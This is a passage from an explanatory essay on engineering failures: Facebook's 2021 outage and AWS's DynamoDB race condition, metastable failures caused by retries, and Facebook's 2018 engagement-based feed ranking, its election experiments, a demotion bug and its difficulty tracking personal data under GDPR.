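Facebook's engineers would normally have repaired the backbone from their desks, but they relied on that same network to reach the data centres. Their separate emergency network was also down. Many of their tools for investigating outages relied on DNS, so they had stopped working too.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings are hard to get into, and the company had designed the equipment inside to be hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. The engineers needed extra time to get through this security before they could restore the backbone.

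Engineers then had to restore services without causing a second failure. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and if every service had restarted at once, the surge could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded computers. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never held a drill with the whole backbone down. Engineers brought the load back gradually and had no more major failures.

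Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, criticised Facebook's design in *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* (2021), when only the company's short first statement was available. He thought Facebook should have kept some name servers on another company's network, let resolvers keep their copies of its addresses for longer, and run a separate network for controlling its equipment. With the first two changes, users could have found Facebook's address but still could not have reached its data centres. The third is a better idea, but Facebook already had a separate network of some sort and has not explained why it failed.

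### How AWS emptied an address record

The AWS outage began with an error in DNS. Many companies, and many other parts of AWS, use a database service called DynamoDB. Its computers in Northern Virginia share one main address, and software frequently updates the DNS record for that address so that requests go to machines with spare capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* traces the outage to a *race condition* in this software. A race condition is a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order, as when the two cash machines each paid out the last £100 in a joint account.

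A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for the address records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. AWS runs three so that the others can carry on if one fails. Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the one in force. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

Suppose the Planner has just written plan 100. The outage then happened like this:

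1. The first Enactor checks plan 100, which is newer than the plan in force, and starts to apply it. It runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. The second Enactor picks up plan 140, say, and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor starts deleting old plans. At about the same moment, the first Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It made its check long ago and does not check again.
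4. The second Enactor deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now the plan in force, so the address record becomes empty.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan until engineers repaired it by hand.

Each precaution was reasonable, as were those on Flight 72 and the lander. The spare Enactors protected against breakdowns, the check protected against old plans, and the deletions kept the system tidy. The weak point was the delay between the check and the change, which was normally too short to matter.

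### Why repairing the record did not end the outage

The empty record affected DynamoDB for less than three hours, but other services took much longer to recover. The times are in US Pacific time.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The record becomes empty, and programs can no longer connect to DynamoDB in Northern Virginia |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source of the problem |
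| 2:25 a.m. | They finish restoring the records, and connections recover within 15 minutes |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and start restarting the programs that manage AWS's physical servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Those programs are working again, but new virtual machines lack network connections |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off a safety feature that is removing working machines |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start virtual machines normally |
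| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recovers |

The longest delays were in EC2, which rents virtual machines to customers. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. For each physical server, a manager program holds a *lease*, a temporary record that the program is in charge of that server, and confirms it every few minutes. This step depended on DynamoDB, so the leases slowly expired during the first part of the outage. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

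At 2:25 a.m. the managers could use DynamoDB again and tried to renew the leases for all these servers. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and every failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS, which calls this "congestive collapse", had no written procedure for it. After trying several other things, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted managers to empty their queues, and the managers could then renew the leases.

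By then another program had a backlog of network settings to send out, so many new virtual machines started without working connections. AWS's load balancers, which share requests among machines, test each machine and remove any that seem unhealthy. They tested some new machines before the settings had arrived. The machines failed one test, passed the next and failed again, so the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the tests, which set off an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Carhart and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "unwanted oscillation". As with Facebook's name servers, a health check had removed working machines because of a problem elsewhere.

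Other parts of AWS failed in ways their designers had only partly prepared for. The website where customers ask for technical support moved to another region, as planned. It was also designed to keep working if a program that supplies account information did not respond. But the program returned wrong information, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

### How retries can keep a service down

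The lease problem continued after engineers had repaired its cause. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposes a general account of such cases. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary *trigger* overloads a system, and a feedback loop, often caused by retries, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

Suppose a ticket shop's server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 600. If a customer's app gets no reply within two seconds, it abandons the request and sends it again, at most twice. The server handles requests in order of arrival and cannot detect which ones the apps have abandoned. Now suppose the server freezes for ten seconds.

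During the freeze, customers make 6,000 requests and their apps add 8,400 retries, so 14,400 requests are waiting when the server recovers. The server can handle 1,000 requests a second, so it needs more than 14 seconds to clear them, but each app waits only two seconds for a reply. Every reply now arrives after the app has stopped waiting, so the apps send every request three times. The server therefore receives 1,800 requests a second, and the queue grows by 800 a second even though the server is working correctly at full speed.

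Without retries, only 6,000 requests would have been waiting. The queue would have shrunk by 400 a second and emptied in 15 seconds. The table shows how the result depends on the number of retries.

| Retries allowed | Requests per second when every reply is late | Customer load below which the server always recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 333 |
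| 4 | 3,000 | 200 |

The last column is the server's capacity divided by the largest number of times an app can send the same request. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues prove a more general version in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022). Suppose feedback can multiply the load by at most w_L and divide the capacity by at most w_C. A system with normal capacity C will then always recover if its normal load is below C/(w_L × w_C). In the ticket shop, w_L is 3 and w_C is 1. If nothing limits the number of retries, w_L has no upper limit, so no load is low enough to guarantee recovery.

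With two retries allowed, the shop's engineers could end the failure by turning customers away until the rest sent fewer than 333 requests a second, then waiting for the queue to clear. They could also restart the server and discard the queue. AWS's engineers used both methods on the lease managers. That collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS does not call it one. Facebook's outage does not fit, because its services stayed down only while the backbone did, but the surge that its engineers avoided during the restart might have caused a metastable failure.

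### How common these failures are and whether engineers can predict them

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one at Twitter that they described from inside knowledge. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they found in public reports, and engineers had to reduce the load directly in more than half. The researchers had to use their judgement where reports were vague. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so these figures are a poor guide to how often smaller metastable failures occur.

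They also caused such failures on purpose. In one experiment, a program sent about 6,200 requests a second to a database and retried each failed request up to four times. The researchers cut the main server's processing power for ten seconds. The database recovered after a 78% cut, but after an 80% cut it did not recover in the several minutes they watched, and successful requests fell by about 90%. It did recover when they shortened the 80% cut to nine seconds or reduced the load by about 30%.

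Such a narrow boundary makes it hard to forecast whether a particular event will bring a service down. Huang and colleagues call metastable failures emergent and therefore hard to predict. But an engineer who knows the capacity and the retry limit can calculate a safe load, as in the ticket shop, without forecasting any trigger. Her guarantee holds for a frozen server, a sudden crowd or any other temporary trigger, provided she has correctly calculated the maximum effect of the feedback. In a large system, that maximum may be very hard to find.

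The guarantee would also require the ticket shop to leave two thirds of its capacity idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handling 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Charapko argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that staying below the safe load is sometimes impossible or wasteful, and that engineers should concentrate on resisting triggers and protecting the vulnerable parts.

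Some researchers are trying to predict these failures from models. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulations to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable, and demonstrate the approach on a simple example. Brooker (2021), a software engineer, welcomed the earlier work by Bronson and colleagues but pointed out that control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

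### Staged rollout

Engineers often try a change on a small part of a system and watch what happens before extending it to the rest. This practice, called *staged rollout*, limits the damage from a bad change even if nobody foresaw the problem. In Huang and colleagues' survey, about 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as deploying faulty configurations or code, or bugs that had been there for some time. Staged rollout might catch many of the faulty changes. During an outage in March 2019, Google stopped a configuration change from going any further but also had to reduce the load, so stopping a bad change halfway may not be enough.

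Staged rollout would probably have prevented most of the Facebook outage. Going by the title of Richard's talk, the command drained every backbone router at the same time, moving traffic off all of them. If engineers had run it on one router first, they would have lost only that router. But they meant only to measure capacity, and people do not usually stage a measurement. Facebook relied on the audit tool to recognise a dangerous command. A rule that no command can act on the whole backbone at once would have worked without having to recognise which commands were dangerous, though the software that enforces such a rule can have bugs too.

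Staged rollout would have done little to catch the AWS race condition, because no new change set it off. The fault had been in the software for some time and needed unusual timing to appear. If it would appear about once in ten years of running in one region, a month's trial in one region would have less than a 1% chance of revealing it. Dividing AWS into regions limited the damage, since customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them.

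### Limits on retries

A cap on retries raises the load that a service can survive, as the table for the ticket shop shows. Longer timeouts can also help. When Huang and colleagues let requests to a database with a cache wait two seconds instead of one, it took a larger trigger to cause a lasting failure. But with longer timeouts, programs take longer to notice that a request has failed.

Neither measure would have prevented either outage from starting. At Facebook, a cap on retries would only have reduced the extra queries to other companies' resolvers. A cap might have shortened the AWS outage, but engineers could not simply have limited the lease managers to two attempts per server, because every server needed a lease eventually. The managers needed to process only as many servers at a time as they could finish before the timeout. AWS has promised a similar limit for the program that sends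 out network settings, so that it accepts less work when its queue is long.

### Deliberate fault injection

In *fault injection*, engineers break part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Facebook does this in its storm drills, which it credits with its safe restart. A drill that disconnected the backbone could have shown engineers that the name servers would all withdraw their routes and that the emergency network would not work. But a realistic drill could also have caused the same kind of outage. Facebook said after the outage only that it would look for ways to simulate such an event.

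Tests can do harm. Twitter once ran a peak-load test on an important service that had worked well for years. The extra load lengthened the queue, so the software had more memory to clean up, which slowed it down and lengthened the queue further. Requests kept failing even after the engineers returned the load to its pre-test level, and they had to restart the service.

Fault injection would probably not have found the AWS race condition unless someone happened to delay one Enactor by the right amount. It had a better chance of revealing the problem with the leases. Engineers would have had to cut the managers off from DynamoDB long enough for many leases to expire, then reconnect them. They would also have needed enough servers to overload a manager. If a manager can handle 100 leases a minute and each attempt times out after five minutes, a drill with 400 servers would go smoothly, but one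 with 4,000 could overwhelm the manager. AWS already tested its systems at scale and is now adding tests of this recovery process.

### Model-checking

*Model-checking* software explores every state that a simplified model of a design can reach, as engineers could have done with the lander's touchdown logic. It is well suited to finding race conditions. In a very simple model of the AWS fault, the slow Enactor takes two steps (check and write) and the fast one takes three (check, write and delete). Those five steps can happen in only ten orders. In two of them, the fast Enactor deletes the plan in force. In two more, the slow Enactor tries to apply a plan that no longer exists.

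A model-checker also treats an unusual delay as another possible order of events, so engineers do not have to think of it or guess how likely it is. They do have to include the deletion step in the model and state that the address record must never be empty. They could fix the fault by making the Enactor recheck the plan's age in the same indivisible step that changes the record, or by forbidding deletion of the plan in force.

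AWS engineers have used this method for years. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that the method had found a fault in DynamoDB's design that reviews and extensive testing had missed. The fault could lose data and took at least 35 steps to appear. AWS has not said whether anyone checked the design of the DNS software this way.

At Facebook, a small model could have shown that losing the backbone makes every name server unreachable, if engineers had checked for that. It would not have found the bug in the audit tool, which required tests or a formal proof of the code. Ordinary model-checking also deals poorly with the collapse of Amazon's lease managers, which depended on how long each step took and how many servers were waiting. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues wrote that they used the method to find errors in a design's logic but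 had no comparable way to rule out a slowdown that retries make worse.

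## Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the list of posts that users see when they open the site, to make people interact more with friends and family. The 2021 outage was an obvious failure, but this change was much harder to judge because the software did more or less what its designers wanted. Within about a year, Facebook's own researchers were reporting that publishers and political parties had begun to post angrier material because it spread further. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

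### How the feed orders posts

A *ranking model* is software that predicts how a user will react to each post and orders the feed by those predictions. Facebook has explained its system through an invented user, Juan, who logs in after a day away:

1. The system collects every post that Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared with him since his last visit. It adds older posts that he hasn't seen, and some he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. Users have more than a thousand candidate posts a day on average.
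2. A simple model picks out about 500 of them.
3. Larger neural networks predict how likely Juan is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. They use thousands of signals, such as the type of post and how often he interacts with its author.
4. The system combines the predictions for each post into one score and sorts the posts by score.
5. A last pass adds variety, so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

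Other software checks whether any measures against harmful content should apply to a post. All of this happens in the second or so that the feed takes to load, according to Lada, Wang and Yan in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated in June 2026, still describes the same basic design, in which a simple model chooses about 500 posts and larger models score them.

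The score in step 4 is a weighted sum:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted chance that Juan will take a particular action, such as liking the post, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. The networks learned to make the predictions from data, which makes them hard to explain. The weights are much easier to understand, and they reflect a judgement about which actions matter. The main dispute about the 2018 change is over that judgement.

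### How a disputed post overtakes a popular one

The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The news reports *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) give its original point values from the leaked documents. A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The reports differ on replies to event invitations.

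Suppose one of Juan's friends posts a photo of a kitten and another posts an article claiming that the council plans to close the local park. The table gives invented predictions of how Juan will respond to each post and uses the points directly as weights. The real system used many more predictions.

| Action | Points | Chance for the kitten | Chance for the park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 1 | 40% | 5% |
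| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2% | 8% |
| Expected points | | 1.30 | 3.10 |

Juan is eight times as likely to like the kitten post, but the park article scores more than twice as many points and appears above it. Comments provide 2.4 of the article's 3.1 points. The weights do not depend on what a comment says, so "you are an idiot and a liar" earns the same 30 points as "congratulations".

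Facebook also multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. Metz gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The park article would have scored 0.93 if a stranger had posted it, putting it below the kitten post, and 1.55 if a member of the same group had, keeping it above. The multiplier favoured close relationships, as Facebook intended, but it did not lower the score of an argument among friends.

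Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher because it was likely to start arguments among people Juan had never met.

### Why Facebook made the change

*Hard Questions* (2017), a post Facebook published the month before the change, said the company wanted to be a place for meaningful interactions because people's health and happiness depend heavily on their relationships. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told users that research had found passively consuming media was not as good for them as interacting with other people. He expected users to spend less time on Facebook.

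The documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed show that Facebook was also motivated by falling engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Facebook's teams "never really figured out why", though they suspected that video and other professional content had crowded out posts by ordinary people. They feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives were partly compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them.

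According to Metz, Facebook built the first version in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and it studied experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than usual. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook still made a plain reshare worth five likes. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, points out that the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

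The company also ran three *A/B tests* before launch. An A/B test gives a random share of users a changed version and compares them with the rest. This is a good way to learn how people respond to existing posts, but it could not have shown how publishers would respond to the new weights. Suppose 1% of users have the new version. A political party has almost no reason to write different posts for them, so both groups are shown posts from the same pool. After the launch, the party's whole audience has the new weights, and the posts in the pool can change.

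The launch went well by Facebook's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, a 2019 research note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

### What publishers, parties and researchers reported

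In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments had been long enough to count as significant, they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes in the ranking, before any discount for interactions between strangers.

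That November, a research memo found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. The memo warned that some publishers would take advantage of this.

In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described complaints from political parties about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

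Some of this evidence is weak. Political parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and so did BuzzFeed, which had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. The November memo shows a correlation between negative comments and clicks, but not that the new weights caused either. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics, but that count begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

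Still, political parties in several countries gave similar accounts, the company's own researchers took them seriously, and the effect they described is what one would expect from the weights. There is fairly good evidence that the change rewarded angry posts and led some people to write more of them, but nobody knows how much angrier politics became.

### What Facebook altered, and its reply

Facebook revised the formula several times. By September 2018 it was giving more weight to video in 11 countries, after finding that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. In spring 2020 it removed the downstream boost for posts about civic matters and health, because doing so had reduced the spread of false content in early tests. It also decided to stop counting single-character comments and comments that their authors had deleted.

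Facebook cut the "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5 and planned to cut it to zero around 1 October 2020. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be more "externally defendable". Inverse reports that "love" and "sad" ended up worth two likes each.

In the example above, if all of Juan's likely emoji reactions to the park article were angry ones, giving them a weight of zero would lower its score only from 3.1 to 2.6, still well ahead of the kitten. But after the real change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarises reporting by the Washington Post.

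Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that critics had singled out the wrong emoji. People used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so Cato argued that the extra weight on emoji reactions must have promoted far more loved posts than hated ones. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a post's position depends on the reactions to that post, so the weighting could still raise posts that drew angry reactions.

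The weights also interfered with other safeguards. Facebook could demote a post it considered bad by cutting its score, for example by half. That worked on most posts, but Nieman Lab reports that a few had scores as high as a billion. A post with ten times the score of its nearest rival still has five times that rival's score after being halved.

Facebook disputed the wider criticism. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman. He added that some partisan divisions in the US had been growing long before social media existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. Stone is surely right, but his reply does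 not address the narrower claim in the researchers' memos that the formula rewarded anger.

### Whether the result was unforeseeable

James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. Yet in one leaked document, a staff member, playing devil's advocate, asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. The same person warned that it might also let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook introduced the extra weight in 2017, before the 2018 change.

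The staff member's question is limited evidence that Facebook could have predicted the results. In a company with thousands of engineers, somebody will have raised most of the possible objections to most changes, and reporters pick the warnings that came true out of a leak. The staff member did not claim to know the answer. The question was about emoji and what users would see. It did not cover comments, which counted for six times as much, or what political parties would write.

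Facebook did not know in January 2018 how publishers and political parties would change their posts, and it could not have learned this from a test on a small share of users. It apparently also did not know how differently the formula would work between countries. In Myanmar, for example, people take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, but the formula counted it as a meaningful interaction.

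Somebody at the company suspected that controversial posts would gain from the change. Engineers could have checked this by scoring a month of old posts with both the old and the new weights and looking at which posts moved up. They may have done so, but the published accounts of the preparations describe only surveys about types of interaction and tests of the formula.

By the spring of 2019 the company's researchers had described the problem in writing, so from then on the company was accepting any further harm as a tradeoff, at least for a time. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original author. A year later Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to remove the downstream boost more widely. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but would not launch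 it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Hagey and Horwitz report that the company announced a similar step for political content nearly a year and a half later.

This is Stepanov's account of a meeting, and Facebook had already acted on civic and health posts and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Accepting some harm is not always wrong, because every way of ordering posts favours something. Better analysis can prevent a harm that nobody foresaw, but it does little about one that managers have read about in a memo and decided to accept, unless it shows them that they are wrong about what they would lose by fixing it. Facebook could apparently have reduced the harm from the angry reaction without losing user activity, since users were no less active once the reaction counted for zero in the ranking.

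### The experiments during the 2020 election

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta to measure how feed ranking affects people. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, appeared in *Science* in July 2023. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of them saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the normal ranked feed.

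People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a presentation from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee had already written that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off.

Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Facebook's chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds but cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the content in the chronological feed and 53.7% in the ranked feed. Yet surveys found no significant difference between users of the two feeds in polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation.

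Related experiments had similar results. Guess and his colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including belief in false claims.

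These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that changing one person's feed for three months will change that person's politics. They provide much less evidence about the 2018 change, because they compared a chronological feed with the ranked feed of late 2020 rather than comparing the weights from before and after January 2018. By late 2020, Facebook had already removed the downstream boost for civic posts and was about to stop counting angry reactions.

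The study by Guess and his colleagues also has the same limitation as Facebook's own tests. Parties and publishers were still writing for an audience that overwhelmingly had ranked feeds, so users with chronological feeds saw posts that ranking had helped to shape. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which reports an audit of Twitter's feed, makes this objection. To measure that influence, researchers would need to change the feed for everyone in one country and leave it unchanged in a similar country, which no platform is likely to allow.

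### An experiment whose control group changed

During the 2020 experiment, Facebook changed the ranked feed that served as the comparison, which is like altering the placebo halfway through a drug trial. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, which were emergency measures meant to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. The original paper did not report them.

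Using data from Meta on views of more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. Guess and his colleagues had found that the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures may account for a considerable part of this difference, from which readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

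A rough calculation suggests that the measures do not account for the whole gap between the two feeds. It assumes that they cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24% from 3 November until the experiment ended, a little over half its length, and had no effect on chronological feeds. Without them, the ranked feed's share would still have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's. If the measures had been in force for the whole experiment, the figure would be about 22%. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of false stories around the election might have exaggerated the drop.

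Guess and his colleagues answered in an online letter to *Science*, alongside an editorial by its editor-in-chief. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have changed the results. Courthouse News reports that Meta told the editor it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

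A team with exceptional access to Facebook's data measured a system that was changing during the study. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Unlike the academics, who registered their plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their ranking.

### The fault that promoted posts Facebook meant to demote

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. Posts that outside fact-checkers had marked as questionable were spreading widely when the software should have pushed them down. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (March 2022) cited an internal report in which engineers called the problem a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks".

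The engineers could not find the cause. According to The Jakarta Post (2022), the surge died down after a few weeks and then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, about five months after they had noticed it (six, according to The Verge). Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reports that the fault dated from 2019 and boosted posts by as much as 30% during the spikes.

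Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that the fault affected only a very small number of views, because most posts are not eligible for demotion and other safeguards were still working. This does not necessarily contradict the internal report, because a view can count as exposed to risk if a safeguard might have failed, even if the feed contained nothing for it to stop. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how many harmful posts people saw.

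Osborne attributed the failure to "a software bug" without describing it, but it probably took so long to find for several reasons. It came and went, like the spikes on Flight 72, so an engineer who looked on a quiet day would have found nothing wrong. Misinformation also surges for reasons outside Facebook, such as an election or an epidemic. And nobody has a specification of where each post should appear in Juan's feed, so a post in tenth place that should have been in fortieth doesn't leave an obvious discrepancy, as an overpayment by a cash machine would in the accounts.

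The company's usual metrics were little help in finding the fault. Futurism quotes Osborne as saying that it had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". He meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests how a fault could go unnoticed for two years. Engineers may also have lacked a good way to examine individual cases. In one of the documents that Cameron and colleagues list, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that helped staff understand why a particular post ranked where it did.

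Even without defining a good feed, engineers could have required that a demotion never raise a post's score. Software could have scored a sample of posts with and without the demotion and raised an alarm whenever the demoted version scored higher. Whether this check would have caught the fault depends on where in the ranking process the fault was, which Meta has not said.

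## Facebook's engineers and the uses of personal data

Facebook uses what it knows about people to choose their advertisements and rank their feeds. In 2021, privacy engineers on its advertising team warned in an internal memo that they did not have enough control over how the company's systems used personal data. They could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such commitments. Motherboard, Vice's technology news site, published the memo in April 2022 after retyping it to protect its source.

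The engineers could name the broad kinds of incoming data, such as data from other companies, data from Facebook itself and sensitive data. They compared the mixture to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink to flow only to the permitted parts. According to Information Age's *Facebook Has Lost Control of Your Data*, they wanted "closed form systems", in which engineers can list all the data, where it goes and how the company uses it. Without such a list, they wrote, Facebook had no basis for commitments to outsiders.

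### What the law asks for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, includes a principle called *purpose limitation*. A company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and must not use it in ways incompatible with them. For example, people gave Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and Facebook also used the numbers to suggest friends and help advertisers. It stopped after the news site Gizmodo and academic researchers exposed this. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 4% of its global revenue.

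A promise never to use those phone numbers for advertising covers every program at the company, including programs that engineers will write next year, so one forgotten program can break it.

Engineers also need to turn the promise into something a computer can check. *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR* (Carroll, 2022) quotes a line from the memo saying that some data from people who had opted out "is used in training but not in ranking or targeting". Suppose a woman opts out of having her page likes used for advertising. Facebook might stop using those likes to choose her advertisements but still use them to train the model that chooses everyone's advertisements. Whether it has kept its promise depends on whether training counts as use. In *Approaches and Challenges to Purpose Limitation across Diverse Data Uses*, the Meta engineer Rituraj Kirti acknowledged that translating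 such restrictions into code was "not yet a well defined concept in the industry".

### How engineers lose track of data

*Data lineage* means tracing which data came from which earlier data. Copying is the simplest way to lose track of where data came from, because when an engineer copies a column into a new table under a new name, the old table's restrictions do not automatically follow. Joining two tables, which means combining their matching rows, creates a table whose sources may have different restrictions. Model training is even harder to trace, because it adjusts the model's weights slightly in response to a huge number of examples. The final weights depend on the data of everyone in those examples, but nobody can search the weights for one person's data.

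Meta (2025) illustrates lineage with the religion that people can enter in Facebook Dating. The company may use it to suggest matches but not to personalise other Facebook products. In an invented version of this case, Amina enters "Buddhist" and her answer reaches three systems:

| System | What it stores | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dating profiles | religion: Buddhist | Dating only |
| Error log | A copy of her whole profile, as text | None |
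| Training data for the matching model | group: 3 | None |

An auditor looks for advertising programs that read anything labelled "dating only" and finds none. But one advertising program reads the error log and another reads the training data, neither of which has the label. If the auditor searches for the word "Buddhist" instead, she finds the log but misses the training data, where the code for Buddhists is 3. And if the advertising team has already trained a model on that data, adding the label now will not remove what the model has learned.

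Meta's tools for tracing lineage face the same difficulty. One of them samples requests to Meta's web servers and compares the values that arrive with the values the software stores. If they match, or one contains the other, the tool reports a flow with high confidence. In one of Meta's examples, the software receives "Catholic" and "Christian" but stores only the number 2, a count of the answers. The tool finds no match and can report the flow only with low confidence, so a person has to review it. Meta also analyses its code without running it. This can find flows that the sample missed, but it can also report flows that never happen.

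### What the engineers told the court

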